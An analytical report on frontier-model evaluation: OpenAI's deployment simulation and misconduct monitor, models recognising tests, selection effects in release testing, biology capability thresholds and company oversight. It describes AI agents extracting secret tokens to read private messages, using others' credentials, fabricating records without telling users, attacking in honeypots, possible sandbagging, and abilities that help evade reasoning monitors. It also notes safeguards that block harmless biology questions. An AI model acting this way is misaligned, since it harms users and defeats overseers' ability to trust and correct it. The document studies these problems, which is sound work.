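Deployment simulation is meant to make the test cases more representative by starting from real work. OpenAI took tasks that its employees had given to Codex, its coding agent, kept each conversation fixed up to the last turn, and had Sol and Astra each produce a new final turn. Because both models got the same 54,218 tasks, the comparison is not affected by people giving a new model different work from the old one, as can happen in live monitoring.

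A third model, the simulator, supplies the tools' responses. Astra may run a command that nobody ran in the original session, so there is no recorded response to replay. The simulator generates one, and can execute code in a reconstructed copy of the files to make it more accurate. If the simulator omits an obstacle that the real system would have imposed, Astra has no chance to break a rule by bypassing it. If the simulator's responses contradict one another, Astra may identify the session as simulated.

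To check the simulator's realism, OpenAI showed Sol pairs of sessions and asked it to pick the real one. Sol wrongly picked the one with Astra's simulated turn 42.6 per cent of the time, not far from the 50 per cent expected from guessing. A more capable model might detect differences that Sol did not.

Another model, the monitor, reads each final turn and rates any misconduct from 0 to 4. Level 3 is for actions that a reasonable user would probably not anticipate and would strongly object to. In one example, a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications. Astra extracted a service's secret access token and used it to read messages on Slack, the company's chat system, without asking permission.

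The monitor raised 34 flags at level 3 or above for Astra (0.063 per cent of tasks) and 73 for Sol (0.135 per cent), so Astra had 53 per cent fewer. If the flags are independent, the 95 per cent interval for the reduction is about 30 to 69 per cent. Milder flags were also less common for Astra, at 13.62 per cent of tasks compared with 19.46 per cent for Sol. Astra was flagged more often than Sol in one category, searching for credentials such as passwords and access keys.

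Monitors can miss misconduct, so AISI treats the counts from its own cheating monitor as lower bounds. Missed cases would not affect the comparison if OpenAI's monitor missed the same share for both models. But Astra tends to write shorter reasoning than Sol and to leave out evidence that monitors rely on. Astra's advantage would disappear if the monitor's detection rate for its serious misconduct were only 47 per cent of the rate for Sol's (34/73). A gap that large is hard to believe for deleted data or disabled alarms, which are visible in the model's actions, but more plausible for subtle deception.

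The expected number of flags is the rate multiplied by the number of tasks. In a company that ran a million such tasks a month, Astra would receive about 630 serious flags a month and Sol about 1,350. Astra's figure is based on 34 flags, so sampling error gives it a range of roughly 430 to 880. A company that busy would still have 20 or more of these incidents to look into every day, even though OpenAI reasonably calls the prevalence very low. If people trusted Astra more and gave it over 2.15 times as many tasks as they gave Sol, Astra would receive more flags in total than Sol did.

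These forecasts apply only to work like that done by OpenAI's employees, and OpenAI cautions against using the results as a direct measure of safety for outside customers. They also count only one turn per conversation, so a long session would have more opportunities for misconduct.

Level 4 flags are for actions that belong to a broader misaligned plan, and neither model received one. By the rule of three, the rate of such flags could still be as high as 55 per million tasks. The rate of the misconduct itself could be higher, because nobody knows how well the monitor would detect a real case. Its only level 4 flags so far have been false alarms or came from artificial cases made to test it. If it would catch half of real cases, the bound doubles to 110 per million.

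There is some evidence that the method predicts real behaviour. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* describes OpenAI's forecasts for the earlier GPT-5.4. When the real rate of a type of misbehaviour changed by at least a factor of 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction correctly 92 per cent of the time. In 8 of 11 such categories in the full paper, the simulation's estimate of the rate was also more accurate than assuming the previous model's rate would continue. This second result is weaker evidence, because a method with no advantage would do at least as well about 11 per cent of the time.

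### Whether the model knew

A model may behave well in a test because it would behave well anywhere, or because it recognises the test. We would expect few failures in the test either way, but more failures in real use if the model behaved well only because it recognised the test. OpenAI suggests treating a test much like a contaminated benchmark if the model reasons about how it is being graded.

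The latest models often show such awareness. Apollo found it in the written reasoning of 41.1 per cent of Astra's samples at a high reasoning setting and 50.6 per cent at the maximum. The figure for GPT-5.5 at the high setting was 27.7 per cent. The summary in GPT-6.2 Astra's card, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports more signs of awareness than in GPT-6 Astra but gives no figure. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96 per cent of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

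Anthropic's own figure for Mythos 5.2 is 43 per cent, but it measures something narrower. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal states reviewed each test transcript, and a judge decided whether awareness of the test had shaped a substantive choice. The figure for Claude Opus 5 was 32 per cent. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic gives little or no indication of whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Without that information, readers cannot correct the other results for the effect of awareness.

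This awareness was one reason Apollo didn't treat Astra's low rates of misbehaviour as substantial evidence about its alignment. The 20,000 clean control runs don't contradict that view, because the rule of three only bounds the failure rate under test conditions.

A rough calculation shows how often Astra would have to recognise the test for awareness alone to explain its low rate of falsifying labels in the baseline runs. Suppose Astra would falsify labels as often as Sol, 36 per cent of the time, when it did not recognise the test, and never when it did. To reach its observed rate of 0.17 per cent, it would have to recognise the test in 99.5 per cent of runs. It mentioned being tested in only 50.6 per cent. But a model can recognise a test without saying so, and since every run used much the same scenario, a model that recognised it once might recognise it nearly every time.

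OpenAI tried to separate the two explanations in its deployment simulation. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6 per cent of the simulation's tasks, and Sol's in 2.8 per cent. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model showed awareness, at least 87 per cent of the tasks remained, and Astra still had about 57 per cent fewer level 3 flags than Sol. This is good evidence that visible awareness does not account for the improvement, but it does not rule out an effect from awareness that the models' reasoning did not show. Transformer, a news site that covers AI, notes that Astra writes out less of its reasoning than earlier models, so its true rate of awareness may be higher than measured.

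Awareness of being tested can also distort results in either direction. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 noticed a test in 2025, it generally behaved unusually well. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* describes how Anthropic suppressed the internal signals associated with artificial scenarios. Misbehaviour then increased in some cases, but the model remained at least as well aligned as its predecessors, so awareness explained only part of its improvement.

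OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports the opposite effect. Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen compared six models' behaviour in the Respecting Warnings test with their behaviour in similar situations in real Codex use. According to figures in Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), all six respected warnings less often in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, although they mentioned being tested far more often there.

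The models' beliefs about the test's purpose seem to have mattered more than whether they noticed the test. They succeeded 61.3 per cent of the time when they correctly guessed that it was about respecting warnings, but only 22.8 per cent of the time when they guessed that it was about resisting malicious instructions, presumably because they took the warning itself for an attack and thought it right to ignore it. The test matched real situations only approximately, and it overstated the models' failure rates. It was still useful for ranking models, because those that scored better in the test tended to do better in real use.

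The honeypot results also show that awareness does not guarantee good behaviour. According to the LessWrong critic's reading of the card, Sol reasoned about how it would be graded or monitored in 97.6 per cent of its honeypot runs, yet it attacked in more than half. Astra reasoned this way in only about half of its runs and never attacked.

A related problem affects capability tests, in which models may underperform on purpose without evaluators being able to detect it reliably.

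### When passing is a condition of release

A developer that releases only models that pass its behaviour tests will always have good results to publish. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says a model must pass a safety review before each new stage of development and use, and that the company held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. Thanh Niên's *OpenAI hủy công bố mô hình AI vì lo ngại an toàn*, based on an AFP report, quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that the model fell short on staying within its permitted scope and on how it reported its work to users.

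Such a policy is sensible, but it can weaken the evidence from a pass. Suppose that 50 of every 1,000 candidate versions (checkpoints) of a model are sound and always pass, while the other 950 have a serious flaw that the test misses one time in ten. Then 95 flawed versions pass along with the 50 sound ones, so only 34 per cent of the versions that pass are sound. If half of the candidates had been sound, the figure would be 91 per cent. A card that reports only the released version's results looks the same in both cases, so readers would also need to know how many versions failed first.

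Training in response to the results makes the problem worse. Each time a developer trains away the failures a test finds, the flaws that the test can't detect remain. After enough rounds, almost any version of the system will pass, including one with a serious flaw that the test can't detect.

OpenAI's best reply is that it built the Auto-review and Respecting Warnings tests after Astra had finished training, so the training could not have aimed at them. Astra did much better than Sol on both, which is evidence that it learned something more general than how to pass particular tests. OpenAI also published Astra's 19 per cent failure rate on Respecting Warnings, so it did not publish only tests with perfect scores. And it does not require a new model to improve on every measure before release. It released the GPT-5.6 models even though their card reported that they were more inclined than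 GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user intended.

A developer can still use a test built after training to choose between finished versions. The advantage of building the test late also lasts for only one generation, because OpenAI tracks such tests from model to model and can train the next model knowing the results. OpenAI now also gives auditor agents a lot of computing power to look for misconduct, and lets them change the task after each attempt. They have found models using other people's credentials, and inventing records to replace lost ones without telling the user. Training a model to pass this kind of search is harder than training it to pass a fixed test, but a developer can still end up training away only the misconduct that the auditors find.

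## Thresholds: how a score triggers a safeguard

If a system must pass a test before release, someone has to decide beforehand what counts as a pass. For dangerous capabilities, developers call this cutoff a threshold, but they use the word for three different things.

A capability threshold describes an ability in words. OpenAI's High threshold for biology, for example, concerns whether a model can meaningfully help a novice create a known severe threat. No test measures this directly, so OpenAI also chooses indicative thresholds, which are scores it treats as signs of the ability, such as 80 per cent on one set of questions. A model at High must have matching safeguards. This rule applies to the ability, not the score, so somebody has to judge whether the score shows the ability.

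Two companies can set different indicative scores for the same test. OpenAI and Anthropic both use a set of virology questions from SecureBio, on which 36 human virologists averaged 22.1 per cent. Anthropic considers a score notable if it reaches that average. OpenAI uses 31 per cent, its estimate for an expert at the 80th percentile. A model that scored 25 per cent would exceed Anthropic's indicative score but not OpenAI's, though the latest models score over 50 per cent, above both.

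A company can also change its own thresholds. Anthropic's test of whether a model can design DNA that evades screening has two levels of concern. In June 2026, Anthropic defined "high concern" as evading every screening method for at least one of ten pathogens. By September, it required a model to meet all five grading criteria for all ten pathogens on every method. Under the old definition, a model could reach high concern without reaching low concern. The new definition fixes that problem but also makes high concern much harder to reach. Claude Mythos 5.1 was far from meeting the new definition, with one pathogen out of ten.

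### Ruling in, ruling out and "cannot rule out"

To rule a capability in, a developer has to show that the model has it. To rule it out, the developer has to show that the model lacks it. One test rarely does both well. Suppose that 95 per cent of models with a dangerous capability would pass a test, but that 60 per cent of models without it would pass too. If a model was equally likely to have the capability or lack it before the test, Bayes' rule gives

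probability of the capability after a fail = 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.40) = 11 per cent

probability of the capability after a pass = 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.60) = 61 per cent.

Failing some tests is strong evidence that a model lacks a capability, while passing them is only weak evidence that it has it. Written tests of laboratory knowledge are probably like this. A model that could guide a novice would need to know most of the answers, but a model that knows them may still be a poor guide, as the Boston laboratory trial suggested. Developers could therefore use these tests to rule the capability out only as long as models failed them.

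In 2025, Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 would give significant help with weapons, and released the model under stronger safeguards, which it called ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3).

Adding safeguards can be the right decision even if the model probably lacks the capability they guard against. Suppose the safeguards cause a loss of 1 unit but would avert an expected loss of 50 units if the model has the capability. They are then justified if the probability that it has the capability is above 2 per cent. A company that estimates this probability at 11 per cent after its tests should therefore add them. So the presence of a safeguard does not show that the developer found the capability.

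Precaution can burden legitimate users. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that the company launched Claude Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked. This let Anthropic offer the model for other work, but it also kept biologists from getting answers to harmless questions.

### Inability arguments and safeguards arguments

A developer making an inability argument claims that a model could not cause the harm even if someone removed its protections and used it skilfully. A developer who accepts that the model may have the capability can instead make a safeguards argument, which claims that the protections will keep people from misusing it.

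In its June card for Claude Mythos 5, the model behind Fable 5, Anthropic treated two weapons thresholds differently. For known weapons (CB-1), it assumed the model had the capability and relied on its protections. For novel weapons (CB-2), it argued that the model was not capable enough to reach the threshold.

A safeguards argument fails if someone steals the model's weights and runs it without the classifiers, though a sound inability argument would still hold. Anthropic concedes that a sophisticated state making a determined attempt could have a significant chance of reaching Mythos 5's unprotected biological abilities, for instance by theft. An inability argument fails if someone finds a better way to use the model than the testers did, and there may then be no other protection. Anthropic partly guarded against this by restricting biology in Fable 5, even though it had placed the model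 below CB-2.

Refusals help a safeguards argument, because they show a protection working, but in an inability argument they are only missing answers.

### GPT-6 Astra's biology finding

OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra four tests related to the High threshold, all on laboratory know-how or finding the fault in a failed experiment. The table compares Astra's scores with the expert baselines that OpenAI uses as indicative thresholds. "Refusals" includes answers that withheld part of what the question asked for.

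| Test | Expert baseline | Refusals counted as wrong | Refusals excluded | Refusals counted as right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting, some with images (322 questions) | 31% | 55.8% | 60.2% | 63.1% |
| ProtocolQA, errors in published protocols (108) | 54% | 41.4% | 43.1% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge (60) | 80% | 63.3% | 86.4% | 90.0% |
| TroubleshootingBench, errors in unpublished protocols (156) | 36.4% | 48.4% | 57.0% | 63.5% |

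OpenAI publishes two scores, *w* with refusals counted as wrong and *r* with refusals counted as right. The model therefore refused a share *r* − *w* of the questions, and its score on the rest is *w* / (1 − (*r* − *w*)).

Astra is above the baseline on two of the four tests if refusals count as wrong, and on three if they count as right or are excluded. Only the result on the tacit-knowledge test depends on this choice. Astra needed 48 correct answers out of 60 to reach the baseline on that test and gave 38, so it needed 10 more from the 16 questions it refused. Blind guessing would have added about four, for a total of 70 per cent. If Astra had done as well on the refused questions as on the others, it would have added about 14. It is therefore plausible that Astra belongs above the baseline on this test, but only if the refused questions were not much harder than the rest.

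The baselines are uncertain too. The 80 per cent for tacit knowledge is a panel's joint score, which makes it stricter than a line set by a strong individual, because a group's vote usually beats most of its members. OpenAI based the other three lines on the 80th percentile of individual experts, but it tested only 12 experts for TroubleshootingBench and 19 for ProtocolQA. The 80th percentile is roughly the third-best of the 12 and the fourth- or fifth-best of the 19, so testing a few different experts could have moved either line by several points.

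Astra's result on ProtocolQA is also less clearly below the baseline than the score alone suggests. With refusals counted as correct, Astra scored 45.4 per cent on 108 questions. The 95 per cent interval for that score is about 36 to 55 per cent, which just includes the baseline of 54 per cent.

OpenAI counts Astra as above the threshold on three of the four tests and concludes that, as a precaution, it should treat the model as High. It does not explain how many tests a model has to pass to be treated as High, so counting two instead of three has no stated consequence. The difference probably had no practical consequence either, because OpenAI describes keeping its High safeguards in place, not introducing them. The scoring of refusals would matter much more for a model that a company wanted to place below High for the first time.

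### Four tests for the Critical threshold

A model reaches OpenAI's Critical threshold for biology if it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new kind of threat, or complete the whole engineering cycle without human intervention. OpenAI suspects that designing a new pathogen is one of the main obstacles, and chose four prediction tasks to stand in for parts of that work. The table gives the better score OpenAI reports for Astra on each task.

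| Test | What the model predicts | What the task stands in for | Line | Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAV capsid | How well altered shells of a gene-therapy virus package | Engineering viruses with less trial and error | 0.600 | 0.528 |
| SHP2 | How small changes affect a human protein's function | Designing new features that make a pathogen harmful | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Coronavirus–ACE2 | How well bat coronaviruses enter cells through various mammals' receptors | Reasoning about which hosts a virus can infect | 0.75 | 0.45 |
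| Phage–plasmid | Which mutations appear next in a virus of bacteria and in the plasmids it evolves alongside | Anticipating how a virus evades its host's defences | 9.40 or lower | 12.58 |

The three scores use different scales. The AAV score is a correlation between predicted and measured rankings, while the SHP2 score is roughly the share of the variation the predictions explain. The phage score is a penalty that grows as the model assigns lower probabilities to the mutations that actually occurred. If this penalty is averaged per mutation and uses natural logarithms, the threshold corresponds to a typical probability of about 1 in 12,000 for each of those mutations, and Astra's score to about 1 in 290,000.

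OpenAI drew on a survey of 14 outside experts and internal discussion to set three of the lines. It set the fourth, for AAV, with less formal guidance from experts. OpenAI acknowledges that setting the first three was difficult and expects to revise its methods and thresholds. It does not give the experts' individual answers, so readers cannot tell whether they broadly agreed on 0.60 for SHP2 or whether the figure is a compromise between very different views. Astra is so far below these three lines that a modest error in them would not change the result, but it is closer to the AAV line.

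Anthropic also has an AAV test from Dyno Therapeutics, with a much lower threshold. Anthropic counts a model's performance as notable if it beats a simple use of ESM-2, a free protein model. ESM-2 scores 0.288 on OpenAI's version, so Astra would easily pass a threshold of that kind. The tasks differ, since OpenAI supplies 5,000 labelled examples and Anthropic's basic version supplies none. The thresholds also differ in purpose. Anthropic treats a pass only as an early indicator, as with the RNA task, whereas OpenAI wants a score that signals possible Critical capability.

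OpenAI does not claim that every route to Critical capability requires these skills at these levels, so scores below all four lines do not rule it out. The tests do not measure whether a model can think of a new threat, which OpenAI names as another likely obstacle, or whether it can run a full engineering cycle on its own. They also measure only the model's predictions, which an expert working with it could correct using laboratory results and specialised software.

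SecureBio's tests, which OpenAI reports in the same card, give some reason for caution, because they suggest that a model that predicts poorly by itself may still be able to build a tool that predicts better. When SecureBio asked a helpful-only version of Astra to rebuild biological AI models from published papers, the rebuilt models reached 83 per cent of the published performance, compared with 69 per cent for those built by GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra was also the first model SecureBio had seen produce designable proteins within the tests' limits on time and computing power.

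Comparing Astra with the previous model, Sol, supports OpenAI's conclusion more firmly than the threshold lines do. Astra scored 0.528 on the AAV test, compared with Sol's 0.529, and 0.45 on the coronavirus test, compared with Sol's 0.43. The improvement was larger on SHP2, from 0.30 to 0.40. These results make a sudden jump in biological design ability unlikely, wherever the true danger level lies, but they don't show whether Sol was already closer to that level than OpenAI believed.

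### Anthropic's move away from yes-or-no findings

Earlier versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy required the company to decide whether each model needed the protections of a particular AI Safety Level, so it described many tests by whether they could rule a capability in or out. Version 3.0, adopted in February 2026, still requires Anthropic to address whether a model has crossed each capability threshold. But Anthropic explained in its April card for Claude Mythos Preview that the new version puts more weight on the assessment of overall risk in the company's Risk Reports.

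Yes-or-no findings had become harder to support by then. Mythos Preview saturated many of Anthropic's most objective tests. The company was left with performance trends, which it called noisy, and users' reports, which it called subjective.

A yes-or-no rule is easy for outsiders to check, but it treats a model just below the threshold the same as one far below it. An argument about overall risk can account for this difference and justify safeguards before a model crosses any threshold. But it also makes it harder for outsiders to tell which result would have changed the decision.

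Anthropic also rewrote the CB-2 threshold. Under the April version, a model crossed it if it significantly helped threat actors, such as moderately resourced teams with expert backing, make and use weapons far more destructive than past catastrophes like COVID-19. Anthropic acknowledged that, read very literally, Mythos Preview and many other models already gave significant help simply by making such people more productive. It meant a larger change, comparable to continuous access to a world-leading expert, and expected to revise the text.

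By June, a model met the policy's threshold only if it could "functionally substitute" for the scarce experts without whom a well-resourced team could not develop a novel weapon. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, lists the new threshold among the changes to the policy. In the month the new wording appeared in a card, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors. That uplift is close to what the April text described, but the model did not meet the June threshold.

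The company announced the revision and its reasons before Mythos 5 came out, so it does not seem to have changed the threshold just to let that model pass. But a model can now be "below CB-2" even if it gives threat actors significant help with novel weapons, as long as they would still need a rare specialist.

### The finding for Mythos 5

Anthropic said its CB-2 judgement was much less clear for Mythos 5 than for earlier models. The strongest sign of the capability came from an exercise in which six biologists with doctorates, three of them experts on plant disease, each worked with a specialist in using language models. The teams had 16 hours to plan a defence against an invented crop disease. Two of the three teams without a plant disease expert outperformed all three teams that had one. Graders estimated that the plans would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI.

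Anthropic took this as a sign that the model had cancelled out the specialists' advantage, but six teams provide little evidence for that. If specialists and generalists were equally good, generalists would take the top two places by chance one time in five. The ranking is therefore consistent with equally good teams, but also with a small advantage for either group. All the teams used the model, so the exercise does not show how far apart they would have been without it.

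But experts found that the model rarely produced new ideas and tended to go along with a flawed plan, sometimes after noticing the flaw. In a separate trial, five teams used it to plan a catastrophic biological attack, and every plan had critical gaps. Anthropic also gave less weight to impressive test scores, reasoning that AI is usually less useful in real work than on well-specified tasks. It concluded that Mythos 5 was near but below the threshold.

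### Mythos 5.1 and the small panel of experts

In September, Anthropic also placed Mythos 5.1 below CB-2. The model still had both of Mythos 5's main weaknesses, and experts identified two others. It sometimes misrepresented the conclusions of papers that it cited correctly, and it presented guesses as estimates without hedging. Better prompting and software reduced some of these problems, but the model still had a shortage of new ideas.

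That shortage is the most important part of the argument. A well-resourced team would probably have people who could catch many of the model's errors, so those errors alone would not show that the team still needed a world-leading specialist. The model's inability to supply the missing idea is better evidence of that need.

The outside reviewers who disputed the budget for the RNA-design task accepted the conclusion but criticised its dependence on a few people's opinions. They thought fewer than ten experts might have taken part, and noted that only three had rated the model's help with chemical weapons. On a scale from 0 to 4, two of the chemists gave the model a 3, meaning it was comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and the third gave it a 0. The median is 3 and the mean is 2, so one person's experience makes a large difference to how the result is described.

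Anthropic points out that no expert has yet given a model a 4, the level of a world-leading expert. The strength of this evidence depends on the panel's size. Suppose one in five suitable experts would have given Mythos 5.1 a 4. A panel of three would include none of them 51 per cent of the time (0.8³), and a panel of ten would include none 11 per cent of the time. The experts' detailed descriptions of the model's failures add to the evidence, but a larger panel would have strengthened the rule-out considerably.

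The reviewers also worried about speed. They had seen no new automated test for CB-2 since May, and studies with human experts take time. If models improve faster than experts can study them, a company may have to decide with less evidence about each new model.

*Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* argues that a model more capable than one already treated as CB-1 must be treated as CB-1 too, so Anthropic needed no new finding for CB-1. Conversely, a threshold ruled out for a stronger model is also ruled out for a weaker one. Both inferences hold only if the models rank in the same order in biology as they do overall. That was uncertain here because the biologists who had tested both models rated Mythos 5.1 equal to or below Mythos 5.

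### Safeguards without a crossing

Anthropic gave Mythos 5.1 the same expanded restrictions on biology as Mythos 5, although neither model had crossed the CB-2 threshold. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* observes that companies are making many of their real decisions about models that fall between thresholds. It proposes keeping the existing thresholds as red lines and adding warning levels between them, based on how much a model reduces particular bottlenecks.

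Such levels would turn some of Anthropic's voluntary precautions into rules that outsiders could check. Choosing a score would still be difficult, because each warning level would need its own tests and indicative thresholds. But these levels might be easier to set than CB-2, because measuring progress on one bottleneck is simpler than deciding whether a model can replace a world-leading scientist.

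The question came up again in November with Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic also placed below CB-2. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz agreed with the decision but asked what higher number would have triggered the threshold. Mowshowitz was not convinced that Anthropic's method would detect a step change in advance, because each model does a little better than the last and nobody has said how much total improvement would cross the threshold.

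The results quoted in that review show why it would be hard to set a numerical threshold. In a new planning exercise, graders estimated that the teams' reports would have taken 15 working days without Mythos 5.2, compared with 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. The estimate for Mythos 5 in June was 72.5. The older model was surely not five times as useful. The tasks had changed, so the same number of working days saved can mean different things in different exercises. Feasibility ratings, on which no report scored above 3 out of 10, might be a better basis for a threshold, but Anthropic would also have to keep the task and the grading standard the same from model to model.

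Anthropic can adjust the precautions themselves more gradually. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that the public version, Fable 5.2, still blocks most biology research tasks and passes them to Opus 5. But in early testing it blocked about 40 per cent fewer biology requests than Fable 5.1. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before. If so, the drop means fewer false alarms and does not imply that Anthropic's view of the risk has changed.

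### Stein-Perlman's charge

Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs websites that track AI companies' safety work, argued in 2025 that companies were publishing test results without explaining why the results implied safety. OpenAI had said that its models were close to meaningfully helping novices create biological threats. Its o3 model matched or beat experts on three of four biology tests and scored near the maximum on the fourth. Stein-Perlman thought these results suggested that o3 already had the capability, and complained that OpenAI had not explained why it believed otherwise. Google DeepMind had reported six multiple-choice tests for Gemini 2.5 Pro without comparing the scores with those of people. Anthropic had placed Claude Sonnet 4 below its ASL-3 threshold and repeatedly noted that it was weaker than Opus 4, but a model weaker than Opus 4 could still be dangerous.

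Stein-Perlman also accused the companies of poor elicitation. Anthropic scored Claude Sonnet 3.7 at 0.24 on one set of AI research tasks, while the outside evaluator METR had earlier scored the older Sonnet 3.6 at 0.51. Anthropic cautioned that the scores were not directly comparable. On DeepMind's only test of AI research, its model's score rose from about 0.15 to 0.72 when the company allowed several attempts.

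One reader asked who was to decide what a good test is, and found the argument somewhat circular. Another defended the companies' very high bars, arguing that existing tests did not require a model to remember much over a long period or to keep learning, as real work does, so a high score was weak evidence of practical usefulness. Even this reader could not see why Anthropic considered Opus 4 potentially dangerous but not Sonnet 4. A third proposed a simpler rule that would count any model that beat a certain general benchmark as capable of helping with weapons. That rule would be easy to check, but the whole problem would become choosing the benchmark.

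The argument for high bars provides the kind of justification that Stein-Perlman found missing. Anthropic now states a version of it openly when it says that AI is less useful in real work than on well-specified tasks. In the Mythos 5 card, Anthropic also lists the evidence for and against the model having crossed a threshold, and names the weaknesses that decided the matter. This is a substantial improvement on 2025 because a critic can now dispute a particular premise, for example by showing that the model produces original ideas with a better set-up.

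OpenAI's Astra card answers the criticism differently. It reports the expert baselines, both ways of scoring refusals and the conclusion that the model's capability is High. OpenAI therefore no longer has to explain how a model that beats experts could lack the capability, and instead has to show that its safeguards are adequate. The criticism still applies to Critical, where OpenAI does argue from low scores, because the card states the thresholds but explains little about why danger should begin there.

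Stein-Perlman asked what would change each company's mind, and neither has fully answered. Mowshowitz was still asking Anthropic for a number in November 2026, and OpenAI has not said what it would do if a model passed one of the four Critical tests and failed the rest.

Stein-Perlman also doubted that test results would have much effect on companies' safeguards or decisions. The record since then is mixed. OpenAI rated Astra as Critical for hacking because of its test results, which delayed its release by several weeks. Anthropic blocked most biology in Fable 5 because of concerns raised by Mythos 5's results. But Astra's High rating for biology left OpenAI's existing safeguards in place.

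## Who adopts the claim, and who can check it

A finding about a threshold has no effect until someone with authority accepts it. The GPT-6 Astra card covers this step in one sentence, reporting that an internal Safeguards Report informed the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation and that OpenAI's leadership then determined that the safeguards were sufficient for a public launch.

### The path through the company

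OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes the steps behind that sentence. Staff run automated tests and compile the results in a Capabilities Report. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company, reads the report and decides whether the model has crossed a threshold or needs deeper study. If the model has crossed one, staff also write a Safeguards Report, which lists the ways severe harm could occur, the protections against each, the evidence that they work, and the risk that remains. The group can then recommend release, ask for more tests, or find the safeguards inadequate and propose changes. The company's leadership can approve or reject the group's recommendation.

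The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board oversees these decisions and can delay a release. In 2024, OpenAI's *Update on safety and security practices* named Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, as the committee's chair. The committee is more independent than the advisory group, whose members all work for OpenAI. But the company's leadership briefs the committee on the safety tests, so it learns about them largely from the people it oversees.

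At Anthropic, the Responsible Scaling Officer makes the decision. Jared Kaplan, one of the company's founders, took that post in 2024. Having a single officer makes it clearer who adopted a claim. A group may be more likely to notice a weak argument, but outsiders benefit only if they can learn about any disagreement within it. OpenAI records its advisory group's decisions and reasoning, and employees can ask for a summary, but the public has to rely on the system card.

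### What "sufficient" adds to the measurements

The Preparedness Framework requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. Suppose that a model without safeguards would bring a 2 per cent chance of a severe event each year, and that the safeguards would prevent 95 per cent of such events. The remaining chance is 0.1 per cent a year. Two people could accept these numbers and still disagree about whether that is low enough, so calling the safeguards sufficient involves a judgment about how much risk is acceptable.

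The meaning of "sufficient" also depends on what counts as severe. In the Framework, OpenAI defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A cyberattack that cost $20 billion and killed nobody would fall below that threshold. OpenAI does consider some smaller disasters in practice, since one scenario in the Astra card is a financial intrusion with "multibillion-dollar consequences". But a reader who thinks "sufficient" covers all serious harm will take the finding to mean more than the rule requires.

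Other companies' behaviour can change the finding too. The advisory group considers the risk that models released elsewhere already pose. If a competitor releases a model with High or Critical capabilities and weaker safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements. It must first judge that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change, and keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's. The same safeguards could therefore go from insufficient to sufficient without working any better.

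Under the Framework, OpenAI also chooses an efficacy threshold for each safeguard, which is the level of performance the safeguard has to reach. The text of the OpenAI card reports many measurements of the safeguards but not these thresholds. An outsider can therefore see how often the model resisted a set of jailbreaks, but not how often OpenAI required it to resist them.

The 2025 Framework also requires OpenAI to halt development of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. In August 2026, OpenAI paused only the work on Astra that did not comply with its stricter security rules. The card describes safeguards, but to check whether this partial pause followed the Framework, an outsider would also need to know what Critical standard OpenAI had adopted and when.

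The company making these judgements gains from a release, while other people would suffer much of any harm. Suppose a release would earn the developer $2 billion, benefit its users by another $1 billion and cause an expected $4 billion of harm, of which the developer would bear a tenth. The developer would gain $1.6 billion overall, while everyone together, including the developer, would lose $1 billion. Real developers also care about their reputations and about the harm itself, and OpenAI has delayed one model and held back another on safety grounds. The conflict of interest is still a good reason to have someone else check the company's findings, though it does not show that any particular finding is wrong.

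### What outside testers could see

Several organisations tested Astra before its release. The table shows what access they had and one limit on each set of results.

| Tester | Access or conditions | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Three days with a near-final version, including two with its reasoning visible | Could not see GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning, so it compared rates of test awareness with GPT-5.5 |
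| UK AISI | Simulated tasks and tests of the model's written reasoning | Could not complete its tests of how well monitors can follow Astra when it works as an agent |
| SecureBio | Pre-release and helpful-only versions, and two versions with safeguards | Took its knowledge scores from the version that could refuse |
| Irregular | Isolated test environments | No access to the public internet |
| Four private red-teaming firms | A testing interface that showed which stage of the safeguards had blocked a request | OpenAI's criteria determined which jailbreaks counted |

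Outside testers may use methods and look for problems that the developer's staff would not. AISI's supply-chain test, for example, revealed attacks on third parties that OpenAI's honeypot test had not. Outside results are also harder to dismiss as marketing. But the developer decides which version of the model outside testers can test and for how long. Under its Framework, OpenAI seeks outside tests of capabilities if it decides that a release warrants deeper study and such tests are "available and feasible".

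AISI's work on monitoring shows how limited access narrows a conclusion. AISI estimated how hard a mathematics problem Astra can solve without writing out any reasoning, measured by how long the problem would take a person. The estimate was 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 for Sol, though contamination may have inflated Astra's figure. Astra also followed instructions about the form of its written reasoning in 93 per cent of samples, compared with 48 per cent for Sol. Both abilities could help a model evade a monitor that reads its reasoning. But AISI did not test whether Astra evades monitors, and made no claim about how well monitors work on Astra overall. OpenAI's own tests found that Astra could sometimes evade monitors when told to. AISI's results make that finding more plausible but do not replicate it.

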